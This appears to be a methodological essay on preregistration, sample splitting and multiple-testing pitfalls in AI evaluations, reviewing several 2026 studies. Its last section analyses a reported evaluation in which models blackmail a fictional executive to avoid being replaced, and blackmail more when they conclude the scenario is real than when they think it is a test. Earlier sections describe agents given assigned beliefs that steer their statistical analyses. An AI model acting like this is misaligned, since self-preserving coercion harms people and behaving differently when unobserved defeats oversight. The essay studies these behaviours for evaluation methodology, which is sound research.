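An evaluator who expects a pattern to persist in the next version of a model can write the claim down before that version exists. Preregistration means filing a dated plan of a study's hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting the data, so readers can compare the published analysis with the plan. Psychologists took it up after many published findings failed to replicate. In one large project, 97% of the original studies had significant results but only 36% of the repeats did. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, notes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, though researchers who preregister may also differ from others in other ways.

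A preregistered plan protects against selecting favorable results only if the data don't exist yet. A psychologist who hasn't recruited anyone can't know which hypothesis will succeed. But a released language model answers at once, so an evaluator can run the whole experiment privately, keep the version that worked, and then file the plan.

Suppose an evaluator privately tries 20 wordings of an instruction, each on its own set of prompts, and none has any effect. The chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 64%. Registering a plan for that wording and then reporting the result already in hand doesn't lower the chance of a false result. Testing the wording again on new prompts would cut it to 5%, but readers can't tell from the plan which the evaluator did.

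Researchers who train their own models can meet the condition by registering their claims before training. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a model's pretraining, committed its metrics, thresholds and predictions to version control before the data existed or before anyone had read the data. Version control keeps a dated history of a project's files, and the paper's release includes that history, so readers can check the order of events. Where the data already existed, readers have to trust that nobody had looked. The paper lists every prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score. Most evaluators can't train the model they want to study, so they need another source of unseen data.

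### Waiting for the next model

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose to use a model that nobody outside its developer can run yet. They have in mind researchers who use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to label thousands of texts. Such researchers can adjust the prompt until the labels support the conclusion they want, a form of p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one is significant. The protocol has four steps:

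1. The researchers develop their procedure on current models.
2. They file a plan with the exact prompts, the sampling settings, the rules for invalid answers, the statistical test, and a definition of which future models are eligible.
3. They wait for the first eligible model.
4. They run the registered analysis on that model.

The definition must let an outsider decide whether any new release counts. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming families of models, setting thresholds such as a price or a minimum benchmark score, and stating what happens if a provider launches a new family. In their own plan, they accepted general conversational models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, but not small or specialised versions. They would rerun an invalid answer once and drop it if it was still invalid. If more than half of a model's answers were invalid, they would discard the model and move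 to the next.

They tested the protocol on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-written. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the true share should be zero. In the second, a model read 100 pairs of food diaries and chose the day with fewer calories, which was the later day about half the time. Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a result as a hack if the model labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written, or chose the later day in at least 53% of pairs. They then checked whether the same configuration also worked on the next model. The last two rows of this table follow from their published results:

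| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks found | 23 | 44 |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| Hacks that worked again | 26% | 27% |
| Hacks among all usable results | 12% | 24% |

In the diary task, a configuration that had just worked was hardly more likely to work on the next model than any other configuration. Most of these hacks probably worked by chance. Coin flips would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time, and only two of the 184 usable results reached 59%, the paper's threshold for significance at the 5% level. Testing the same model on new diaries would probably have removed most of the hacks too.

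In the review task, hacks carried over to other models about twice as often as expected from the overall rate, so some configurations affect different models in similar ways. For example, asking for ten labels at once produced false positives in three consecutive releases: Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They filed their plan on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Of the seven configurations that had worked on the previous model, GPT 5.4, only one worked on Grok 4.20, but so did four others that had failed on GPT 5.4. A researcher who had waited for Grok 4.20 without filing a plan could have searched for those four and reported one, so the protection comes more from committing to a plan than from using a new model.

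A determined researcher could still try to beat the protocol by registering the configuration with the strongest effect on the current model, or the one that had worked most often so far. These strategies slightly lowered the share of blocked hacks in some settings, but the share stayed at 60% or more. A researcher could also file many plans privately and publish only the one that succeeds. Registries make this harder by blocking near-duplicate plans or by making every plan public after a delay.

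### The cost of changing the subject

The wait for the next model is short. For a plan filed on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026, it averaged 14.5 days, with a median of 10.3. It would usually be longer for a plan limited to one provider.

For an evaluator, the larger drawback is that the test concerns a different model. The researcher Thomas and colleagues describe wants to learn about reviews or diets, so a finding that disappears with another instrument is suspect. An evaluator wants to learn about the model itself, so a claim that GPT 5.4 takes more unapproved actions under a deadline may still be true even if Grok 4.20 doesn't.

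In the protocol's power check, Thomas and colleagues planted real calorie differences in the diary data, and the next model detected them about as often as the original model did on resampled diaries. That is good evidence that a new model can still measure a fact about diaries, but it gives no reason to expect one model's quirk to appear in another.

Waiting for the next model suits claims that should hold beyond one release, such as a claim about every model in a family, though one new model adds only one observation. For a claim about a model already in use, the unseen data have to be answers to new prompts. The evaluator can register the descriptor, the scoring rule and the test, and have someone else draw the prompts afterwards, so that the evaluator can't privately run the model on them before registering.

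Registration can also limit what researchers do after a study has begun. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) fixed the exact command that ran the model and ruled that any recorded deviation would make every claim "descriptive only". A deviation occurred, and the paper applied the rule. The rule is severe, but it prevents people who have seen the results from deciding which deviations matter. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) is more lenient. It allows researchers to change a poor plan, but they must report the original analysis next to the revised one and explain the change.

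### How a few choices become hundreds of analyses

A plan that says only "we will test whether deadlines increase misbehaviour" leaves most of the study open. Vaccaro sorts the choices available to people who experiment with AI agents into seven categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Model | Provider, version, temperature, limit on answer length |
| Environment | Tools, memory, system message |
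| Prompts | Wording, worked examples, order of instructions |
| Design | Tasks, scenarios, number of answers |
| Processing of answers | Parsing, refusals, retries |
| Analysis | Metric, averaging, exclusions, statistical test |
| Reporting | Which models, prompts and pilot runs to mention |

The options multiply. Suppose an evaluator could reasonably use any of three model versions, four wordings, two temperatures, two retry rules, two ways of parsing answers and three metrics. That makes

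3 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 288

possible analyses of a single claim. If there is no effect and each test is valid, about 14 of the 288 will be significant at the 5% level on average. Many of the analyses overlap, which makes the number of false results vary more from study to study but doesn't change this average. With 40 descriptors to choose from, there are 11,520 analyses.

Vaccaro measured anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull a later estimate towards it, across every combination of nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers. On a scale where zero means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the 2,430 results ranged from below zero to above 1. Depending on the combination, a researcher could have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse effect. Some of that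 spread may reflect real differences between the models, and Vaccaro presents the exercise only as an illustration.

She proposes that researchers register the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the sampling settings, the retry limits, and the rules for handling refusals and unreadable answers. If a language model scores the answers, they would also register its version and prompt. To show that a result holds across several prompts or models, they would list them all beforehand and report them all afterwards. The plan can also include decisions that depend on a pilot, such as adding 500 tokens of context if accuracy falls below 20%.

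To deal with private runs, Vaccaro asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and to confirm that data collection hasn't begun. She accepts that people can lie, but thinks a written statement makes lying riskier.

The economist John Horton and colleagues have argued that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy to search for a result without disclosing the search. It also makes it easy for a sceptic to repeat the test on new prompts, which is a stronger check than preregistration. But this check only works if someone repeats the test, and Vaccaro doubts that busy reviewers will.

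### When AI agents choose the analysis

Language models now make many of these choices themselves, as the investigators in DISCO do when they propose hypotheses and pick tests. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) studied how an agent's assigned beliefs affect its conclusions. They gave agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 a dataset and one of four questions, such as how immigration affects support for welfare programmes. They also assigned each agent one of two opposing beliefs about the answer and told it to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 10 statistical models in each of 10 rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. With 20 agents for each combination of belief and question, this produced 160 reports.

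Agents with opposing beliefs tended to report different conclusions on all four questions. On immigration, their average estimates differed by 0.020, or 2 percentage points of welfare support for each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population. The gap was 0.028 among human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same survey. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real link, the agents' estimates still differed by 0.008.

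The two groups began with nearly the same estimates, but these diverged over the rounds. An anti-immigration agent took similar negative estimates as consistent evidence, while a pro-immigration agent attributed them to differences between countries and added controls. The gap widened further when the agents chose which result to report.

Most of the reports passed review. A different AI system found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports. At least two of three human reviewers passed 31 of a sample of 40, although the reviewers often disagreed.

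Miao and colleagues also pooled the immigration analyses from all rounds, including some by agents with no assigned belief. Of the 4,392 that passed review, 71% gave a negative estimate. The middle 95% of estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis, so such an interval left out most of the uncertainty.

The experiment may exaggerate the effect of belief alone, because agents were told to vary their methods widely and to recall their perspective before every round. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) found that calling a hypothesis plausible or implausible had only a modest effect. They ran 4,946 analyses with four language models on three datasets, and decided in advance what quantity to estimate. Asking agents to look for support had a much larger effect. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis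 was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the strongest request for support than under the sceptical prompt. An AI auditor rejected more than half of the analyses from agents asked to seek confirmation, compared with about 22% of the others, but the prompts still shifted the results among the analyses that passed.

An evaluator who tells an agent to find where a safety instruction fails has given it a similar goal. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the agent's prompts along with the code and data. If the agent also logs every analysis it tries, readers can compare the reported result with the others. Miao and colleagues quantify this comparison with the m-value, the probability that another acceptable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme. Of 897 analyses reported by the human teams, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05. The m-value depends on which agents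 and prompts generated the comparison set, and an analysis with a low m-value can still be the right one.

### Registration and sample splitting together

Sample splitting removes the bias caused by searching, but it doesn't stop an evaluator from making further choices after opening the confirmation sample. Two ways of treating refusals and three metrics give the evaluator six versions of the final test. If the six were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 26%. They overlap, so the true figure is lower, but still above 5%.

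Registration prevents this if the plan names one version. But it doesn't fix the original problem unless the evaluator also uses new data. An evaluator who picks the best of 40 descriptors, registers it and tests it on the same 200 prompts is still testing it on the data used to choose it.

| Problem | Splitting alone | Registration alone |
|---|---|---|
| The search found a chance pattern | Protects | Protects only if the test uses new data |
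| The evaluator changes the metric after seeing the confirmation results | No protection | Protects if the plan names the metric |
| The evaluator tries several splits and keeps the best | No protection | Protects if the plan fixes the split |
| The evaluator hides a failed confirmation | No protection | Leaves a public record of the plan |
| The evaluator runs the confirmation test before filing | No protection | No protection |
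| A definition favours one answer in every sample | No protection | Shows that the evaluator chose it in advance |

The immigration data give an example of the last problem. Analyses that used the number of immigrants living in a country mostly gave negative estimates, while those that used yearly migration tended to give positive ones. Splitting the survey in half would probably show the same contrast in both halves. Registering one measure wouldn't make it the right one, but registering and reporting both would show readers how much the answer depends on the choice of measure.

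Evaluators should register their plan after the search and before anyone opens the confirmation sample. Lin suggests a similar two-stage process, in which researchers first register how they will develop and check their prompts, then register the final experiment. The second plan should list one or a few main comparisons, with a correction for multiple testing if there are several, and label everything else exploratory. For the deadline claim, it would include the definition of a deadline, the prompts or the rule for drawing them, the method for scoring refusals, and a single interaction test.

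## How do published AI evaluations handle claims about context?

It is demanding to search one sample, register the claim, and then run a single interaction test on another sample. Four evaluations from 2025 and 2026 show how closely published work follows this plan. They cover novices in a biology laboratory, bidding in auctions, agents that read one-sided documents, and simulated blackmail. For each, a reader can ask who chose the groups and when, whether anyone directly tested the difference between groups, what counts as one observation, and whether unseen data confirmed the claim.

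### Novices in a biology laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading mid-2025 language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

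Only 4 of the 77 people with language models and 5 of the 76 without them completed the three core tasks. In one of those tasks, growing human cells, 69% of the people with models and 55% of those without succeeded (one-sided p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues then asked whether the effect on this task depended on the participant. They left out the later tasks because too few people completed them.

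By their account, they listed most of these subgroup analyses in a plan that they registered after the trial had begun but before they knew who was in which group. The exceptions concerned how much participants used YouTube and the language models. The results were:

| Characteristic | Planned | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology experience | Yes | 0.68 (0.34 to 1.36) | 0.27 |
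| Experience with language models | Yes | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.16) | 0.12 |
| Non-verbal reasoning | Yes | 0.94 (0.39 to 2.27) | 0.90 |
| YouTube searches | No | 0.66 (0.27 to 1.65) | 0.38 |

The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. An odds ratio compares the odds with and without language models, and for this task it is about 1.8. The ratio in the table shows how the odds ratio changes when a characteristic rises by one standard deviation. A table value of 1 means no change, and 0.5 means that the odds ratio halves.

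Each row is an interaction test. The odds ratios linking reasoning scores to success were almost identical among people without language models (1.95, p = 0.02) and people with them (1.84, p = 0.075), but only the first was statistically significant. Without an interaction test, a careless report could have claimed from this difference in significance that language models make reasoning ability less important.

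Hong and colleagues accurately conclude that they identified no subgroup with a substantially different effect, but the trial was too small to rule out large differences. If the estimate of 0.57 is correct, language models raised success from 55% to about 80% among people one standard deviation below average in experience with such models, and did almost nothing for people one standard deviation above. (This assumes that both groups would have succeeded 55% of the time without help.) At the lower end of the interval, success would rise to about 89% in the less experienced group and fall to about 38% in the more experienced one. At the upper end, experienced users would benefit slightly more than others.

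The trial therefore makes it unlikely that the benefit grows steeply with experience of language models, but it leaves most other possibilities open. For the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting that the benefit varied with a characteristic, each standard deviation of that characteristic would have had to multiply or divide the odds ratio by about 2.7 to 3.6. Even the main comparison had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, because far fewer people completed the core tasks than the planners had expected.

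The study also measured some of the characteristics after random assignment. Only 127 participants took the reasoning test, which came at the end of the study. Participants searched YouTube during the trial, and those with language models made fewer internet searches overall, so frequent searchers in one group may not resemble those in the other. The same caution applies to the finding that heavier users of the language models did not succeed significantly more often. Struggling participants may have asked for more help, which would hide a benefit.

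### Twenty prompts in an auction

Language model agents are much cheaper to recruit. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested whether changes to a prompt help such agents bid well in auctions. Three agents each learn what an item is worth to them, from $0 to $49, and submit a secret bid. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. An agent's bid decides only whether it wins, so its best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to it. The difference between its bid and that value measures its error.

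Zhu and colleagues analysed 20 changes to the prompt across four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. They designated four of the changes as primary and judged them by uncorrected p-values:

| Change to the prompt | Average error without it | Average error with it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the bid decides whether the agent wins, not what it pays | $3.20 | $1.95 | 0.015 |
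| Lays out what happens if the bid wins or loses | $3.20 | $1.29 | 0.017 |
| Asks for the worst case of each possible bid | $3.24 | $3.07 | 0.81 |
| Describes the payment as a "price to win" | $3.20 | $3.55 | 0.66 |

They treated the other 16 as exploratory and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, correcting the effects on bids separately from the effects on the short plans that agents wrote before bidding. Two exploratory changes, asking agents to think about what others would bid and telling them to be risk-averse, clearly made bidding worse.

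The evidence for the two successful prompts depends on which tests a reader counts together. Both results are statistically significant without correction. A Bonferroni correction for the four primary tests would require a p-value below 0.0125, which neither prompt meets. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure assigns each finding a q-value, the lowest false discovery rate limit at which it would select that finding. Both prompts have a q-value of 0.034 across the same four tests and 0.068 across all 20 changes. Zhu and colleagues report the uncorrected values and the 0.068, so readers can judge the evidence for themselves.

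The lenient treatment is fair if the researchers chose the four primary tests before they saw the bids. They say they fixed their keyword list for scoring plans and their margins for a negligible effect in advance, but the main text does not say when they chose the four tests. The two failures are some evidence that they chose beforehand, since anyone choosing afterwards would probably have picked more successes.

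Zhu and colleagues clustered their errors by run, which matters a great deal because about 40% of the plans in the main analysis were exact copies of another plan by the same model with the same prompt and value. The largest part of the data has 13,416 plans from 92 runs, or about 146 per run. At that rate, the 600 bids with the first prompt in the table come from about four runs, and the 1,188 bids in the comparison group from about eight. The two successful prompts also share that comparison group, so if its bids happened to be unusually bad, both prompts look better than they are.

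For a claim about language model agents in general, the study has only four observations, one per model. Zhu and colleagues ran an extra test that treats each model as one cluster, and neither successful prompt had a statistically significant effect. With four models, such a test may be unable to produce a significant result. If it works by flipping the sign of each model's effect, there are 16 possible arrangements, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/16, or 0.125.

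The worst-case prompt had an average effect close to zero. Errors fell for Claude and Gemma but rose for Gemini and GPT-4o, and Zhu and colleagues make the subgroup claim that these opposite effects cancel out. The main text contains no direct test of whether the prompt's effect differs between models. If the prompt did nothing, each model's estimate would be equally likely to be above or below zero, and a two-two split would be the most common result, with a probability of 6/16, or 38%.

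Zhu and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5, but a prompt can do little to improve models that already bid close to the best strategy. New runs with the original four models would be a better check on the two successes.

### Predicting 45 documents from five

Agents often act on documents that another program has selected for them. In *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, Usman (2026) measured how much a one-sided selection changes an agent's decisions and examined whether a small test can predict the effect of a large one.

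In the small test, called an audit, a model reads five posts that favour office work or five that favour remote work. It then makes six decisions, such as where a company should hire. In the full test, it reads 45 other posts, of which 35 favour one side and 10 are neutral. Each decision scores 0 for the office-centred option, 1 for a mixed option and 2 for the remote option. The effect is

Δ = (average score after office posts) − (average score after remote posts).

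A negative effect means the model followed the posts, and −2 is the largest possible effect in that direction. Usman ran 20 pairs of readings for each model.

Usman developed the method on four open-weight models, then froze it and tested it on three other model families whose results were still unseen. Three models and six decisions make 18 combinations, called cells. The prediction for each cell was that the full effect would equal the audit effect.

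The audits predicted the full effects fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.855 and an average error of 0.17. Predicting no effect anywhere gave an average error of 0.44. If the audits were about as noisy as the full tests, chance alone would produce an average error of about 0.1. At reviewers' request, Usman also predicted each cell from the development models' average effect on that decision. The error was 0.37, so the audit does more than identify which decisions are easy to sway.

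The average hides some instructive cells:

| Model and decision | Audit effect | Full effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4, work policy | −0.95 | −1.00 (−1.00 to −1.00) |
| Apertus, work policy | −0.90 | −0.85 (−1.00 to −0.70) |
| Apertus, team design | −0.05 | −0.35 (−0.55 to −0.15) |
| LFM2.5, office investment | +0.20 | −0.30 (−0.65 to 0.00) |
| LFM2.5, exceptions to office rules | +0.05 | +0.20 (0.05 to 0.40) |
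| Apertus, performance reviews | +0.05 | +0.35 (0.15 to 0.55) |

For LFM2.5 on office investment, the audit effect and the full effect had opposite signs, but Usman counts this cell as a success. The rule flags a cell if the audit effect is at least 0.20 in either direction, and counts the flag as correct if the full effect is also that large in either direction. All nine flagged cells passed, but the audit effect had the right sign in only eight. The audit also missed 4 of the 13 cells with a full effect of at least 0.20, and Usman warns that an unflagged cell may not be safe.

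In two cells, the model moved away from the posts it had read. The +0.20 for LFM2.5 is weak evidence because it is one of 18 intervals. The +0.35 for Apertus is about 3.4 standard errors from zero and would roughly survive a Bonferroni correction for 18 cells. It is also 1.2 higher than Apertus's −0.85 on work policy, and the standard error of that difference is at most 0.18. Whether and in which direction one-sided posts sway Apertus depends on the decision.

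An earlier version of Usman's study claimed that posts sway models more in one direction than in the other. Usman dropped this general subgroup claim from the new version after testing it directly. For Llama 3.2, the shift away from the model's default answer was larger than the shift towards it, but the difference had a p-value of 0.079 after Holm's correction, which is less strict than Bonferroni's.

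The 18 cells come from only three models, so the significance test shuffles audit effects only among decisions by the same model. Every decision concerns remote work, and every post comes from one pool of 100 that a language model wrote. The held-out results therefore confirm the method for new models and for other posts from that pool, but not for new topics. The method may not work for a new format either, since the audit's prediction narrowly missed significance (p = 0.071) when the 45 posts arrived as a single file instead of a feed.

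### A subgroup that the model defines itself

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learns that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon and is having an affair, which it can use to blackmail him.

Anthropic controlled most of the contexts it compared. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive in 96% of runs when it faced both replacement and a conflict between its goal and the company's, in 86% when it faced replacement alone, and never when it faced neither. Each rate comes from 100 runs of one prompt. Anthropic developed the scenarios by revising prompts until two Claude models misbehaved more often, so the rates describe those scenarios, not office work in general.

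A second comparison has the same limit. Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37% when it was given instructions against such behaviour, but its rate of leaking secrets in another scenario fell only from 96% to 75%. The reductions differ by 38 points, with a standard error of 7 if these rates also come from 100 runs each. The difference is real, but it has been shown only for these two prompts.

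The comparison between "real" and "test" is of another sort. Anthropic added a notice to the prompt which told Claude Opus 4 that it was either in an evaluation or in a real deployment, and asked it to consider which before it acted. The results of 500 runs, with counts worked out from the published percentages, were:

| What the model concluded in writing | Runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real deployment | 107 | 55.1% |
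| Evaluation | 324 | 6.5% |
| Neither | 69 | – |

The 49-point gap has a standard error of 5, so chance can't explain it, and another 500 runs would almost certainly show it again. But Anthropic did not assign the runs to groups, and a confirmation sample would not reveal this problem. All 500 runs had the same prompt, and the model's own reasoning, which varied at random, determined each run's group. Anything else that varied in that reasoning could have influenced both the model's conclusion and its action.

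An invented example shows how this could produce the whole gap. Suppose the model reasons hurriedly in a fifth of runs and carefully in the rest. Hurried runs end in blackmail 70% of the time and careful runs 4% of the time, whatever the model concludes about its situation. Hurried runs conclude "real" 90% of the time, and careful runs 5% of the time. Then the runs that conclude "real" have a blackmail rate of

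(0.18 × 0.70 + 0.04 × 0.04)/0.22 = 58%,

and the runs that conclude "evaluation" have a rate of

(0.02 × 0.70 + 0.76 × 0.04)/0.78 = 6%.

These rates are close to the published ones, but in this example the model's conclusion about whether a run is real does not affect its behaviour. If an evaluator convinced the model that every run was real, it would blackmail just as often.

The influence could also run the other way, if a model already heading towards blackmail tends to describe the situation as real. The written conclusion also may not match what the model has worked out internally. Anthropic warns that written reasoning may not reflect the process behind an action, and says it cannot be sure of its interpretation. Retellings can omit this caution. A passage in thezvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* gives the two rates and adds that models "seem to behave worse when they think nobody's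 watching".

The auction study shows that such associations can be misleading. Agents whose plans correctly stated the payment rule made errors about $1.40 smaller than other agents did. Yet the prompt that explained why honest bidding is safe improved the bids without making correct statements of the rule more common. The worst-case prompt raised the share of plans that mention a worst case from 2% to 43%, but the bids hardly changed. Zhu and colleagues therefore describe the $1.40 difference as an association, not a causal effect.

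Between 16% and 30% of all runs with the notice ended in blackmail, depending on how many of the 69 runs without a conclusion did, compared with 86% and 96% in the two main versions of the scenario. Anthropic controlled which runs included the notice, so the notice probably caused a large reduction. But it both raised the possibility of a test and called for extra deliberation, and either could have made the model more cautious. Anthropic suggests that models may assume a scenario is real unless something prompts them to question it. If so, and if belief alone drove the behaviour, the blackmail rate should have been near 86% or 96% in runs where the model concluded that the scenario was real, but it was 55%.

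To measure how a model's belief that it is being evaluated affects its behaviour, evaluators have to change the evidence it sees. They could write two versions of each scenario, differing only in details that make one look staged, and assign the versions at random. They would then compare blackmail rates over all runs, whatever the model concludes, and use its written conclusions only to check that the details had worked. Suppose the staged details raise the share of runs in which the model concludes "evaluation" from 20% to 80% and lower blackmail by 30 points. If the details affect behaviour only through that conclusion, then the conclusion lowers blackmail by 30/0.6 = 50 points in the runs where the details changed it. That condition is hard to guarantee because a detail that looks staged may also make blackmail seem less useful. Evaluators would therefore need many scenarios with different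 details.

A later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog instead draws its main case studies from runs in which the model does not mention being tested. The researchers acknowledge that this is far from enough to rule out subtler awareness. This approach again selects runs by what the model writes, and a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

The table compares the four evaluations. For the last one, it covers only the comparison between "real" and "test".

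| Evaluation | Who chose the groups, and when | Direct test of the difference | Unit | Confirmed on unseen data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Researchers, mostly before they knew who was in which group | Yes, but with low power | Person | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | Researchers, but the main text gives no date for the four primary prompts | Between prompts, yes; between models, no | Run, with four models in all | No |
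| Usman | Researcher, before the held-out results | Of the pattern across cells | Pair of readings, with three held-out models and one topic | Yes, for new models and posts |
| Anthropic | The model, during each run | None given, but the gap is about 10 standard errors | Run of one prompt on one model | No |
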